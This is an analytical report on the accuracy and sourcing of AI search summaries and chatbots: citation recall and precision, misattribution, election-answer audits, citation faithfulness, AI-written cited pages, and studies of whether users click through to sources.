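The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's AI Overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the stories. Microsoft Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and mostly failed. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many of the "failed" responses still offered useful context and links. The first objection is fair when estimating how often ordinary users encounter propaganda, but it doesn't affect the comparison between tools that received the same questions.

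NewsGuard's propaganda test measured whether answers were right, while its election audit measured which sites they cited, so the two results are compatible. A chatbot can cite a partisan site and still describe a candidate's policy accurately. In the propaganda test, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines did. For Claude, such sites appeared more often in the answers that failed, so poor sources may still contribute to wrong answers.

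Fact-checks may also explain some of the difference. NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 false stories. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others in which models rejected 93% of the false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers are much less likely to have examined claims about a candidate in a single Michigan district, and a site set up to promote that candidate may be one of the few sources that discuss them.

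## Whether the cited pages support the answer

A link to a respected newspaper helps a reader only if the article contains what the chatbot attributes to it. Chatbots sometimes attribute claims to reputable outlets that never made them, as Meta AI did with *Le Point*. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to open the cited pages and compare them with the sentences that cite them.

### Citation recall and precision

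*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) proposed two measures of how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A system that cites ten pages for every sentence might have high recall, but its precision would be low because many of those pages would be irrelevant.

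recall = *S* / *n*

precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

Here *n* is the number of statements, and *S* is the number of those that are fully supported. *N* is the number of citations, and *F* is the number of those that fully support their statement. *P* is the number of citations that support only part of their statement, counted only when the pages cited for that statement together support all of it and no single page does.

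Suppose an answer about the Eiffel Tower has four sentences. The first gives the year it opened and cites a page that confirms the date. The second names the builder and gives the height, and cites two pages, one confirming each fact. The third describes how often workers repaint the tower, but cites a page that only sells tickets. The fourth places the tower in Paris and cites nothing. Citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations count as supporting, so precision is 75%.

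The sentence about Paris lowers recall even though it is true and well known. Liu and colleagues wanted a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact that is obvious to one reader may be new to another.

Researchers put 1,450 queries to four systems in February and March 2023. The queries included past Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. The researchers left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither gave citations within its answers at the time. Thirty-four paid annotators read the answers and the cited pages, and also rated how helpful each answer seemed.

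| System | Recall | Precision | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Without YouChat, average recall would have been 65%.

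The systems with the least precise citations received the highest ratings for helpfulness (a correlation of −0.96). Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, but the researchers offered a plausible explanation. Bing Chat often copied sentences from its sources, which made its citations accurate even when the sentences did not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied material about biological evolution. A system that wrote more freely could address the question better but stray further from its sources.

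Recall also varied by question type, averaging 63.4% for Google queries with a short answer on Wikipedia and 44.3% for the Oxford essay questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that when a search finds no page that answers the question directly, the system generates statements that no page supports.

They did not measure whether the answers were true.

### Identifying and reporting the news

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review published a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism of whether AI search tools could identify the source of a passage. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked eight tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results, so a tool with a decent search engine had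 a fair chance.

The tools generally gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. The paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Some tools made up links, and some cited copies of an article on other sites.

In the test by Liu and colleagues, a link to a copied article would count towards citation precision, because the copy contains the same words as the original and so supports the statement. The Tow Center was testing attribution, and by that standard the link fails because it sends the reader, and any credit, to the wrong publisher. The Tow Center's task is also unusual. Few people paste in a paragraph and ask who wrote it, so the results don't show how often a chatbot cites the wrong page in answer to an ordinary question.

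The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a broader test with the BBC later that year. Journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries reviewed AI assistants' answers to questions about the news in 14 languages. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. The reviewers found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers, where attributions were missing, misleading or wrong, and major inaccuracies in 20%, including invented details and outdated information. Some answers must have had both kinds of problem, since these two shares add up to more than 45%.

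Here, too, one product did much worse than the rest. EBU (2025) found significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, and attributed this largely to poor sourcing. The overall figure therefore overstates how often people using the other assistants would have met problems.

The BBC ran its own smaller study earlier in 2025, and a comparison with those results showed some improvement. According to the full EBU report, though, the results from all the broadcasters can't be compared directly with that study. The BBC and EBU do not appear to have published a second joint round in 2026.

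### Correct answers with inadequate links

Answers can become more accurate while the pages they link to support them less. Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, measured both accuracy and support in Google's AI Overviews at the request of the *New York Times*, whose article appears in The Star as *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. It ran them in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

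Two of the errors differ in whether a reader could have corrected them from the cited pages. When asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, the Overview gave 1987, which was a year too late. It linked to a Facebook post that gave no date, a travel blog that was inexact and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. A reader who opened all three would still not have known the answer. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the Overview answered that there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organisation's own list of members, which included him. Anyone who followed that link could have corrected the answer.

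*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, reports that 39% of 1,609 Overviews from Gemini 3 were correct and had sources for every claim. Another 52% answered the question correctly but included at least one claim that the cited text did not support. The remaining 9% were wrong.

This standard is strict, since an Overview could give the right year for the museum and still fail because of an unsourced remark about its garden. The cited text supported 67% of the Overviews' individual claims. The two figures are roughly consistent, because each Overview made about three claims. If each claim independently had a 67% chance of support, all three would be supported only 30% of the time (0.67³).

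Support from the cited text was also a poor indicator that an Overview was correct. The cited text supported about two-thirds of the claims in correct Overviews and about half of those in wrong ones. A reader who found one sentence of a wrong Overview in its source could easily have trusted the rest.

The most widely quoted result is that support worsened as accuracy improved. According to The Star, 37% of correct answers had inadequate links in October and 56% did in February. According to Webb, however, these are shares of all the Overviews that Oumi compared, including the wrong ones. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The comparison covers only the 158 questions for which Oumi could collect usable Overviews and citations in both rounds. The share of Overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell by 14 percentage points, from 52% to 38%. Treating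 the rounds as separate random samples gives a margin of error of about 11 points, so the share probably fell, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

Webb suggests that newer models, which reason at length before answering, may invent more. Gemini 3's answers may also include more facts from its training, given without a source, or facts from pages that Google does not display. In either case, the answers could become both more accurate and harder to check.

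Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three points on a corrected version that Google made. This addresses the mistakes but not the difference from real searches. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so the 9% figure probably overstates the error rate for everyday searches. The *Times* article multiplies that rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Its estimate assumes that every search is like a SimpleQA question and produces an Overview, but Grossman and colleagues got one for about half of real searches.

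### Comparing the rates

Whether these studies appear to show progress over time depends on which figures a reader picks.

| Test | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Sentences that their citations fully support | 51.5% |
| EBU, 2025 | News answers without a serious sourcing problem | 69% |
| Webb, 2026 | Claims that the cited text supports | 67% |
| Webb, 2026 | Overviews that were correct, with support for every claim | 39% |

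Comparing the 51.5% with the 67% or the 39% does not show whether citations improved or got worse in three years, because the tests differed. The annotators in 2023 could look anywhere on a cited page, whereas Oumi checked only the passages the links pointed to, which makes support harder to find. Oumi's questions all had short factual answers, the kind for which Liu and colleagues found the highest recall. The tests also covered different systems. The EBU's category of sourcing problems includes wrong attribution, which neither of the other tests measured.

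Tests that repeat the same method are better evidence of change, and they suggest that accuracy is improving. Oumi's accuracy figures rose between October and February. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026), which tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions in two rounds, also found improvement. But it found that the answers were still incomplete and inconsistent, and that they directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Among these studies, only Oumi's comparison of 158 questions measured citation support more than once, and it suggests that support got worse.

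### Voting rules and the version tested

Several more tests in 2026 covered elections, and their error rates differed widely. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. Gardner, founder of the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) that the group found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers from seven AI products. The tests used different questions and products, and a "clear" error is presumably a narrower category than any error, so neither figure is a general error rate for AI answers about elections.

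Gardner's project asked questions about 63 close races, taking them word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers. In a sample from that month, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, but only 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

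Anthropic disputed whether the test results described the Claude that voters use. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), the company objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The testers replied that they had got comparable results on the web version.

The objection is reasonable in principle, since a developer interface may leave out the consumer app's system prompt and filters. A company could instruct its app to refer anyone who asks about registration deadlines to an official website. A test through the developer interface would then record errors that no user of the app would see. The test could also make the app look better than it is if researchers turned on web search for every question and the app searched only for some.

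If the web results were comparable, missing safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors. That check is better evidence than the general argument because it compares the two versions of the product itself. How much better depends on how closely the questions and dates matched, since a company may change how it handles election questions in the weeks before a vote.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, had the same difficulty with its own test in June. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers about voting in ten US states for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. They reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, with search turned on. Meta offered no comparable access, so they typed the questions into its chatbot by hand, and they warn that its results are not directly comparable with the others.

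Of the answers to ordinary voter questions in English, 12% were outdated or wrong and another 16% were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or a form of identification. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64%. Across models, 71% of answers in English and 55% in Spanish were accurate and complete. The researchers chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and asked each question only once, so they treat differences between models as only indicative.

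Citations were little help in telling which answers were right. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were similarly accurate, although they cited very different numbers and kinds of sources. Meta's error rate was about the same whether or not its answers cited social media. Even a good citation may be hard for a Spanish speaker to use. In Gardner's project, only 15% of the links to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

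Several errors in chatbots' answers about elections came from the pages they cited. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that when the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots for more than 3,000 local voter guides, many of the mistakes came from websites that were themselves wrong. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes a polling firm, Wedgewood Polls, that admitted in October to making up survey data. Its numbers had appeared in major poll aggregators, including the *New York Times*, and in chatbots' answers about 15 races. An answer that accurately repeated one of these polls and linked to an aggregator would have passed any test of whether the cited page supports the answer.

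### What automated graders get wrong

Reading cited pages is slow. The annotators in the 2023 study took about four minutes per answer, so large studies increasingly use another language model as the grader. It receives a claim and the text of the source and decides whether the source supports the claim.

The grader may not have the text that the system used. Oumi analysed only Overviews in which every link pointed to a specific passage that Oumi could find on the page. It then assumed that Gemini had received those passages, the page titles and the web addresses. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may also have used the rest of the page or sources that Google did not show. If the museum's opening date was two paragraphs below the linked passage, the grader would mark the date as unsupported, but a reader could find it by scrolling down. The selection left Oumi with 1,609 Overviews from more than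 4,000 searches, and the excluded ones may have had better or worse citations.

Graders also have to decide what counts as support. Oumi's grader, HallOumi++, can label a claim as "inferred", "embellishment" or "common knowledge", among other categories. If a source gives a singer's birth and death dates and the Overview gives the singer's age, the source supports the age only if the reader does the subtraction. Webb does not explain which labels the totals counted as unsupported, and reclassifying a frequently used label could change the result considerably.

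Then there are plain mistakes. If researchers know how often a grader errs, they can correct for it:

*u* = (*r* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Here *r* is the share of claims the grader marks as unsupported, *a* is the share of supported claims it wrongly marks, *b* is the share of unsupported claims it misses, and *u* is the corrected share of unsupported claims. Suppose a grader marks 33% of claims as unsupported and misses 3% of the unsupported ones. The corrected share is 34% if it wrongly marks no supported claims, but 26% if it wrongly marks 10% of them.

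The correction is therefore only as good as the human check behind it. Oumi's check of HallOumi covered 25 Overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Even with no errors in 25 independent checks, the true error rate could be as high as about 11%. All 25 Overviews were also accurate, so the check gives little evidence of how the grader handles wrong answers. Webb is right that a grader can be useful without being perfect, but a sample this small leaves a wide range of possible error rates. Oumi also sells tools for building such graders, which is another reason to want an outside check.

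de la Fuente and colleagues used automated grading more sparingly. For ordinary voter questions, a language model flagged possible errors and seven analysts made the decisions, using answers that the researchers had compiled from official sources. The flags may still have drawn the analysts' attention away from errors that the model missed. For the 600 answers to questions built on false or misleading claims, a language model did the grading alone. Analysts reviewed a 5% sample, about 30 answers, and judged its work 92% to 100% accurate.

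A grader that judged support perfectly could still miss a misleading citation. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, give the example of a chatbot that recommends a product on the strength of a review whose writer earns money from the sale. The review supports the recommendation, but the reader doesn't learn about the payment. They propose a separate check with four yes-or-no judgements, each scored 1 or 0:

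*R* = *I* × *A* × *M* × (1 − *D*)

*I* is 1 if the source has a relevant tie to the subject, *A* if the answer adopts the source's claim, *M* if the tie affects how a reader should understand that claim, and *D* if the answer discloses the tie. *R* is 1 only when an answer adopts such a source's claim without disclosing a tie that matters. If evidence for any of the four is missing, the case stays unresolved, so failing to find a payment does not count as proof of independence. Zhou and colleagues want people to label the test cases independently, because the accuracy of a model that grades answers should not be measured against its own labels. So far they have tested their software only on invented records with the judgements already filled in, so the tests don't show how often real answers leave out such ties.

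## Pages read but not cited, and cited pages written by AI

Checking citations covers only the pages that a system chooses to show. The system may have read other pages too, or written a sentence from memory and found a link for it afterwards. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, splits the probability that an answer cites a page into two parts:

P(cited) = P(exposed) × P(cited, if exposed)

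Here "exposed" means that the model received the page. Suppose a system retrieves a city council's page for 80% of questions about recycling but cites it in 10% of those cases. It retrieves a blog for 10% of the questions and cites it in 80% of those cases. The system therefore cites each page in 8% of its answers, so an auditor who saw only the citations would think it treated the two pages alike.

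### Pages visited and pages cited

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, measured the difference between the pages models visited and the pages they cited. They used 13,929 answers that eleven models with web search wrote in March and April 2025. The answers came from LMArena, the website behind Yang's data on news citations. The researchers counted the pages in each model's search log as visited and the pages linked in its answer as cited. They discarded numbered citations that led nowhere and links to pages missing from the log.

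| | OpenAI (GPT-4o) | Google (Gemini) | Perplexity (Sonar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no page visited | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

Across all the models, 15.6% of answers had no page visits in the log. The models presumably wrote most of these from memory, though an answer would also show no visits if the log had failed to record them.

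OpenAI's gap of zero is probably misleading. About 7% of the links in GPT-4o's answers went to pages that were not in its log, and when the researchers tried OpenAI's own search screen, it showed far more visits. They suspect that OpenAI removes most uncited pages from the log before outsiders see it, which would mean that a company can get a gap of zero by disclosing less.

The researchers also estimated the gap for a typical question about current affairs by multiplying the probability of any gap by its average size when there is one. This gave about 3.0 uncited pages for Gemini (70.3% × 4.3), 3.1 for Sonar and 0.2 for GPT-4o. But the estimate assumes five search results for every model, and Sonar usually visited ten pages, so its figure understates how many it left uncited in practice.

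Strauss and colleagues call the gap between pages read and pages cited "exploitation", which is too strong a term for what the logs show. They assume that every logged page was relevant because the company had already filtered out the rest. But a model may still have read a page that contained nothing useful, and a human writer wouldn't cite such a page either.

The researchers have better evidence that companies could cite more. Each question went to two models, so they could compare how many more citations a model gave for each extra page it visited. The figure ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, and it varied more among models from the same company than between companies. For Perplexity's reasoning models it was about 0.44, more than twice the figure for some of its other models.

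Gemini's 92% comes from LMArena data collected through developer interfaces, so it isn't a reliable description of the app today. In a later test of the interfaces the public uses, Allaham and Diakopoulos found citations in 91.2% of 2,848 responses from four products, and Gemini cited about seven pages per response.

### Correct and faithful citations

A system may also cite a page that had no influence on the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the page supports the statement, which is roughly what citation precision measures. For a citation to be faithful, the page must also have helped cause the model to make the statement.

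For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training, then cite a retrieved page that agrees. The citation is correct because the page supports the answer, but it is not faithful because the model didn't use the page to produce the answer. Some systems work this way by design, writing the answer first and then searching for supporting pages. Others write the answer and its citations together, which makes faithful citations possible but does not guarantee them.

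The researchers tested a system of the second kind, Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it real questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it without context to the end of a different passage, and asked the same question again. The new answer repeated the phrase in 63% to 70% of cases, and the researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for it.

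The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. But 57% is the rate at which one model cited a planted phrase under one condition. Ordinary citations contain no planted phrases, so the figure doesn't show how many of them are unfaithful. The test is good evidence that the model attached some citations by matching words, but weaker evidence that the answers came from memory, because the model could have taken the fact from the original passage and then cited the altered one as well.

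A more direct test would be to change the fact in the passage. If someone edited the passage to name Hamburg as the capital, and the model still answered "Berlin" and cited the passage, the answer could not have come from it. The researchers include such a condition in their account of faithfulness but did not test it. Outsiders would struggle to run this test on a commercial product because they can't edit the pages it retrieves.

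A correct citation is enough for a user who only wants to check a claim. Someone trying to fix an error has more reason to care whether the citation is faithful, meaning that the model used the cited page to write its answer. If a newspaper corrects its article, an answer that the model wrote from memory may stay wrong even though it cites that article.

### Cited pages that AI wrote

The cited page may itself be AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The chatbots cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, rated 3,056 of those (16%) as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. That count excludes another 283 pages rated only "possibly" AI.

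Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). ChatGPT's figure seems to be a share of all the pages it cited, including those the researchers could not read, so it is probably too low.

Most of the flagged pages were on sites that the systems rarely cited, and the 25 most-cited sites supplied only 2.9% of them. But 28 flagged pages came from Factually, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", and others came from Reddit and US government sites. The researchers checked 200 flagged pages by hand and found no disclosure of AI use on any of them. AI-written pages can be accurate, and the researchers did not check whether these were.

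The 16% is low compared with the web as a whole. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate that AI has written about half of new English-language articles since early 2025. The search systems may be filtering out AI-written pages, but they also cite older articles and official documents, which would lower the share even without filtering.

### How detector errors change the 16%

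A detector such as Pangram is a model trained on many examples of human and AI writing. It learns which patterns of wording are more common in each and scores new text on those patterns. It has no direct evidence of who wrote a page, so it can flag a person's work as AI-written (a false positive) or miss text that AI wrote (a false negative).

Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 200 human texts published before 2022 and 200 texts they generated with newer models, and it classified all 400 correctly. In a second test, it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. The true miss rate may be lower, because nobody confirmed that AI wrote all 105.

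The formula for correcting an automated grader's count works here too, with AI-written pages in place of unsupported claims. If the detector flags 16% of pages, the results are:

| False-positive rate | Corrected share if it misses none | Corrected share if it misses 31.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| 1.5% | 14.7% | 21.6% |
| 5% | 11.6% | 17.3% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 10.2% |

The detector made no errors on 200 human texts, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so on this evidence the corrected share is between roughly 15% and 23%. The researchers treat 16% as a lower bound, which is reasonable if false positives are as rare on cited pages as in the test.

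The detector's error rates may be different on the cited pages. It was tested on research abstracts, Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and news stories, but the cited pages also include health leaflets and company websites, which are often written in formulaic prose. Many recent authors also use AI to correct their grammar. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-written pages and caught every AI-written one, more than a quarter of the pages it flagged would be human work.

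### Other counts, and Google's AI Overviews

Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, asked whether Google's AI Overviews cite AI-written pages more readily than human-written ones. They used real search queries on subjects where bad information could harm someone's health or finances. The Overviews were more likely to cite AI-written pages than human-written pages at the same search rank. Most of the difference came from cited pages that did not appear in the ordinary search results.

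Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector, studied 29,000 queries from the same public dataset. Its report, Lambert's *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*, puts the AI-generated share at 7.7% for cited pages within Google's top 100 results and 12.8% for those outside it. The overall 10.4% is a share of all cited pages, including those the detector could not classify. Without those, it would be about 12%, which is a fairer comparison with the 16%.

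Ahrefs' *38% of AI Overview Citations Pull From The Top 10* explains that Google generates extra searches from the user's question and does not disclose them. Publishers who use AI can cheaply produce a page for every narrow question, and such pages might rank well in these searches. Citations of AI-written pages therefore don't show that Google prefers AI-written text.

Definitions affect the totals more than detector errors do. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, reports in *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing* that 87.8% of the pages cited in Overviews were at least "AI-assisted", a category that could include a human-written article with a few machine-edited sentences. The marketing company Graphite found that 42.7% of ChatGPT's citations in June 2026 were to pages that a detector labelled "AI" or "mixed". Most of Graphite's questions asked for comparisons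 of products, businesses or people, and the share was 27.5% for its more general questions.

### Graphite's simulation

Graphite's figure comes from *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026), which also simulates what happens when a model retrieves articles based on its own answers. Druck and Smith began with 1,019 questions and the real pages that ChatGPT or AI Overviews had cited when answering them. A model answered each question ten times from those pages. They then had the model expand an answer into an article, made the article available as a source, and repeated the process for up to 30 rounds.

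For questions that compare named things, answers counted as collapsed when all ten named the same things. For other questions, they counted as collapsed when a model judged every sampled pair to be paraphrases. Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. In the most realistic version, where the new articles competed with the original pages in a search, the share of 742 comparison questions whose answers gave identical lists rose from 7% to 74%.

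One question was about the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site. At first the ten answers varied, and half included a streamer called xQc. After five rounds, all ten listed the same people, including xQc but not Ninja, who had often appeared in the early answers. When the researchers reran the simulation, different names remained at the end, so the final list depended partly on chance.

The model's preference for its own work seems to cause the effect. Early in the simulation, it cited articles based on its own answers 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human ones. This was partly because its own articles answered the question more directly. But after controlling for eight quality ratings, Druck and Smith still found an advantage of 26 percentage points for the model's own articles and none for other AI-written pages. So answers won't necessarily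 converge just because a high share of cited pages are AI-written. Convergence would also depend on how many of those pages repeat the same model's answer to the same question, which nobody has measured.

The simulation probably exaggerates the speed of any real narrowing, because Graphite added no new human-written pages and told the model not to change the answer when writing each article. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* notes that Graphite has a commercial interest, since it advises companies on how to appear in AI search, and that the study does not show that collapse is already happening. OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios only that they keep improving their systems. Like Peterson's argument about knowledge collapse, the simulation identifies a mechanism, but its rates are not forecasts.

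### What a retrieval log would let an auditor check

A complete log would record whether the system searched, the terms it used, the pages returned, the passages given to the model and the pages it cited. Strauss and colleagues propose a standard format in which each page has a relevance score and a hash, a short code computed from its text or address. An auditor could then list every page the model received and check whether any uncited page scored higher than the cited ones. For AI Overviews, the search terms would help explain why some cited pages don't appear in the ordinary search results.

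Asking the question again is a poor substitute, because the cited pages can change from one day to the next. Tannenbaum, who works for a company that monitors citations in AI search, compared the pages that three products cited when asked the same commercial questions on consecutive days. On average, only about a third of the pages cited on either day were cited on both (a Jaccard similarity of 0.33). The test used just 15 questions.

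A hash of the text reveals no copyrighted material and can confirm that a saved copy matches what the model read. It can't recover a page that has since changed, so someone would also have to keep the copy. Even a perfect log would show only that a passage reached the model, not that it influenced the answer. To test that, an auditor would need to remove or alter the passage and run the model again.

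Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies may withhold their logs because they fear legal liability, don't want to expose unreliable retrieval, or don't want to give publishers evidence to use in demanding payment. The companies themselves have not stated these reasons. There are stronger reasons not to publish the logs. Search terms can reveal a user's illness or debts, and public relevance scores would help marketers who already write pages to attract chatbot citations. But a company could still show the logs to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

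## Whether people open the sources

Whether a narrow answer limits the information someone sees depends partly on whether they open the links beside it. For example, an AI Overview about a medicine might mention only its benefits, but a reader who opens some of the cited pages may still learn about the side effects.

### Clicks on Google's results page

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025. Pew studied 900 American adults who had installed an app that recorded the address of every page they visited. In April, the researchers reran the 68,879 Google searches these people had made in March 2025, and 18% produced an AI summary. They inferred what each person did after a search from the next address in that person's record.

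People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

This comparison can't show that the summaries caused the difference. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks what year a bridge opened may need only a short answer, while someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website. Because Pew ran the searches again weeks later, it must have misjudged in some cases whether a person had seen a summary. Such errors would usually make the two groups look more alike.

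PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* reports that Google said Pew's study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately* quotes Pew's reply to the BBC that web analytics firms had found much the same. Two weeks later, Google's head of search, Reid (2025), made the company's fuller case in a blog post, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*. She wrote that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier and that fewer people were clicking straight back to the search results, but gave no figures. Pew and Google could both be right, because total clicks can hold steady while clicks per search fall if people search more.

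In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the cause directly with a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 American Chrome users in January 2026 and had them install an extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up. Another 396 used Google as usual. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure if there was one.

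On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups clicked at about the same rate (0.63 and 0.66), as expected if they differed only in whether they saw Overviews. Only Overviews at the top of the page reduced clicks, though those lower down may have appeared for different kinds of search.

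The experiment's result is close to Pew's. With the Overview visible, 28% of searches led to at least one outside click, compared with 46% when it was hidden, a relative drop of 39%. Adding Pew's two kinds of click gives 9% of visits with a summary and 15% without, a relative gap of 40%. The agreement may be partly luck, because Pew's figures are rounded and count only the next page a person visited, but it makes it less likely that a flawed method explains Pew's gap.

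The experiment gives little support to Google's other arguments. People who saw Overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks, roughly five more than the other group, a difference well within chance. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen report that visitors who clicked through stayed no longer on the sites and were no less likely to leave quickly. Links inside Overviews supplied about 8% of all clicks. PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks* reports that the fall in clicks was 39.8% in the version revised in June, slightly more than in the first draft.

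Publishers lose readers this way, but it is less clear that users lose anything. The two groups gave nearly identical ratings for the quality of the information and how easily they found it. Someone who got the date of a bank holiday from the Overview had no reason to click. But users can be satisfied with an answer without knowing what it left out, and neither study tested what they had learned.

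### Chatbot users and the wider web

*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) appears at first to contradict these results. It analysed the browsing of 308 American Chrome users, 187 of whom used chatbots. The chatbot users visited at least one outside website in the five minutes after 69.9% of their chatbot messages and 63.6% of their searches. People who didn't use chatbots did so after 59.7% of their searches.

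Gholami and colleagues add that chatbots spread these visits over more sites, but the evidence for this is thin. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, where 1 means all visits went to one site, the average was 0.639 after chatbot messages and 0.644 after the same people's searches, equivalent to about 1.56 and 1.55 equally visited sites. Over whole browsing sessions the order reversed, with 0.634 for chatbots and 0.630 for search. By a second measure, entropy, chatbot visits were more spread out in both cases. The more cautious wording in the draft's abstract, that chatbot traffic is "no more concentrated" than search traffic, fits the numbers better.

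These findings are compatible with Pew's because the two studies measured different things. Suppose someone reads an AI Overview about back pain and then opens their bank's website. Pew's researchers would record that the person left Google without clicking a result. If the person had asked ChatGPT instead and then opened the bank's website, Gholami and colleagues would record a visit to an outside site, because they counted any site opened within five minutes, whether or not the chatbot had linked to it. About a third of the chatbot conversations were requests to create something, such as a piece of writing or code, and in those cases the next site may have been where the user wanted to put the result.

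The studies also cover different products and people. Pew studied summaries on a search page that already offers ten other links, while a chatbot user who wants a second source often has to go elsewhere. Gholami and colleagues recruited most of their participants through Facebook advertisements. The chatbot users among them browsed more widely even without a chatbot, visiting about 17 sites in a search-only session, compared with 15 for everyone else.

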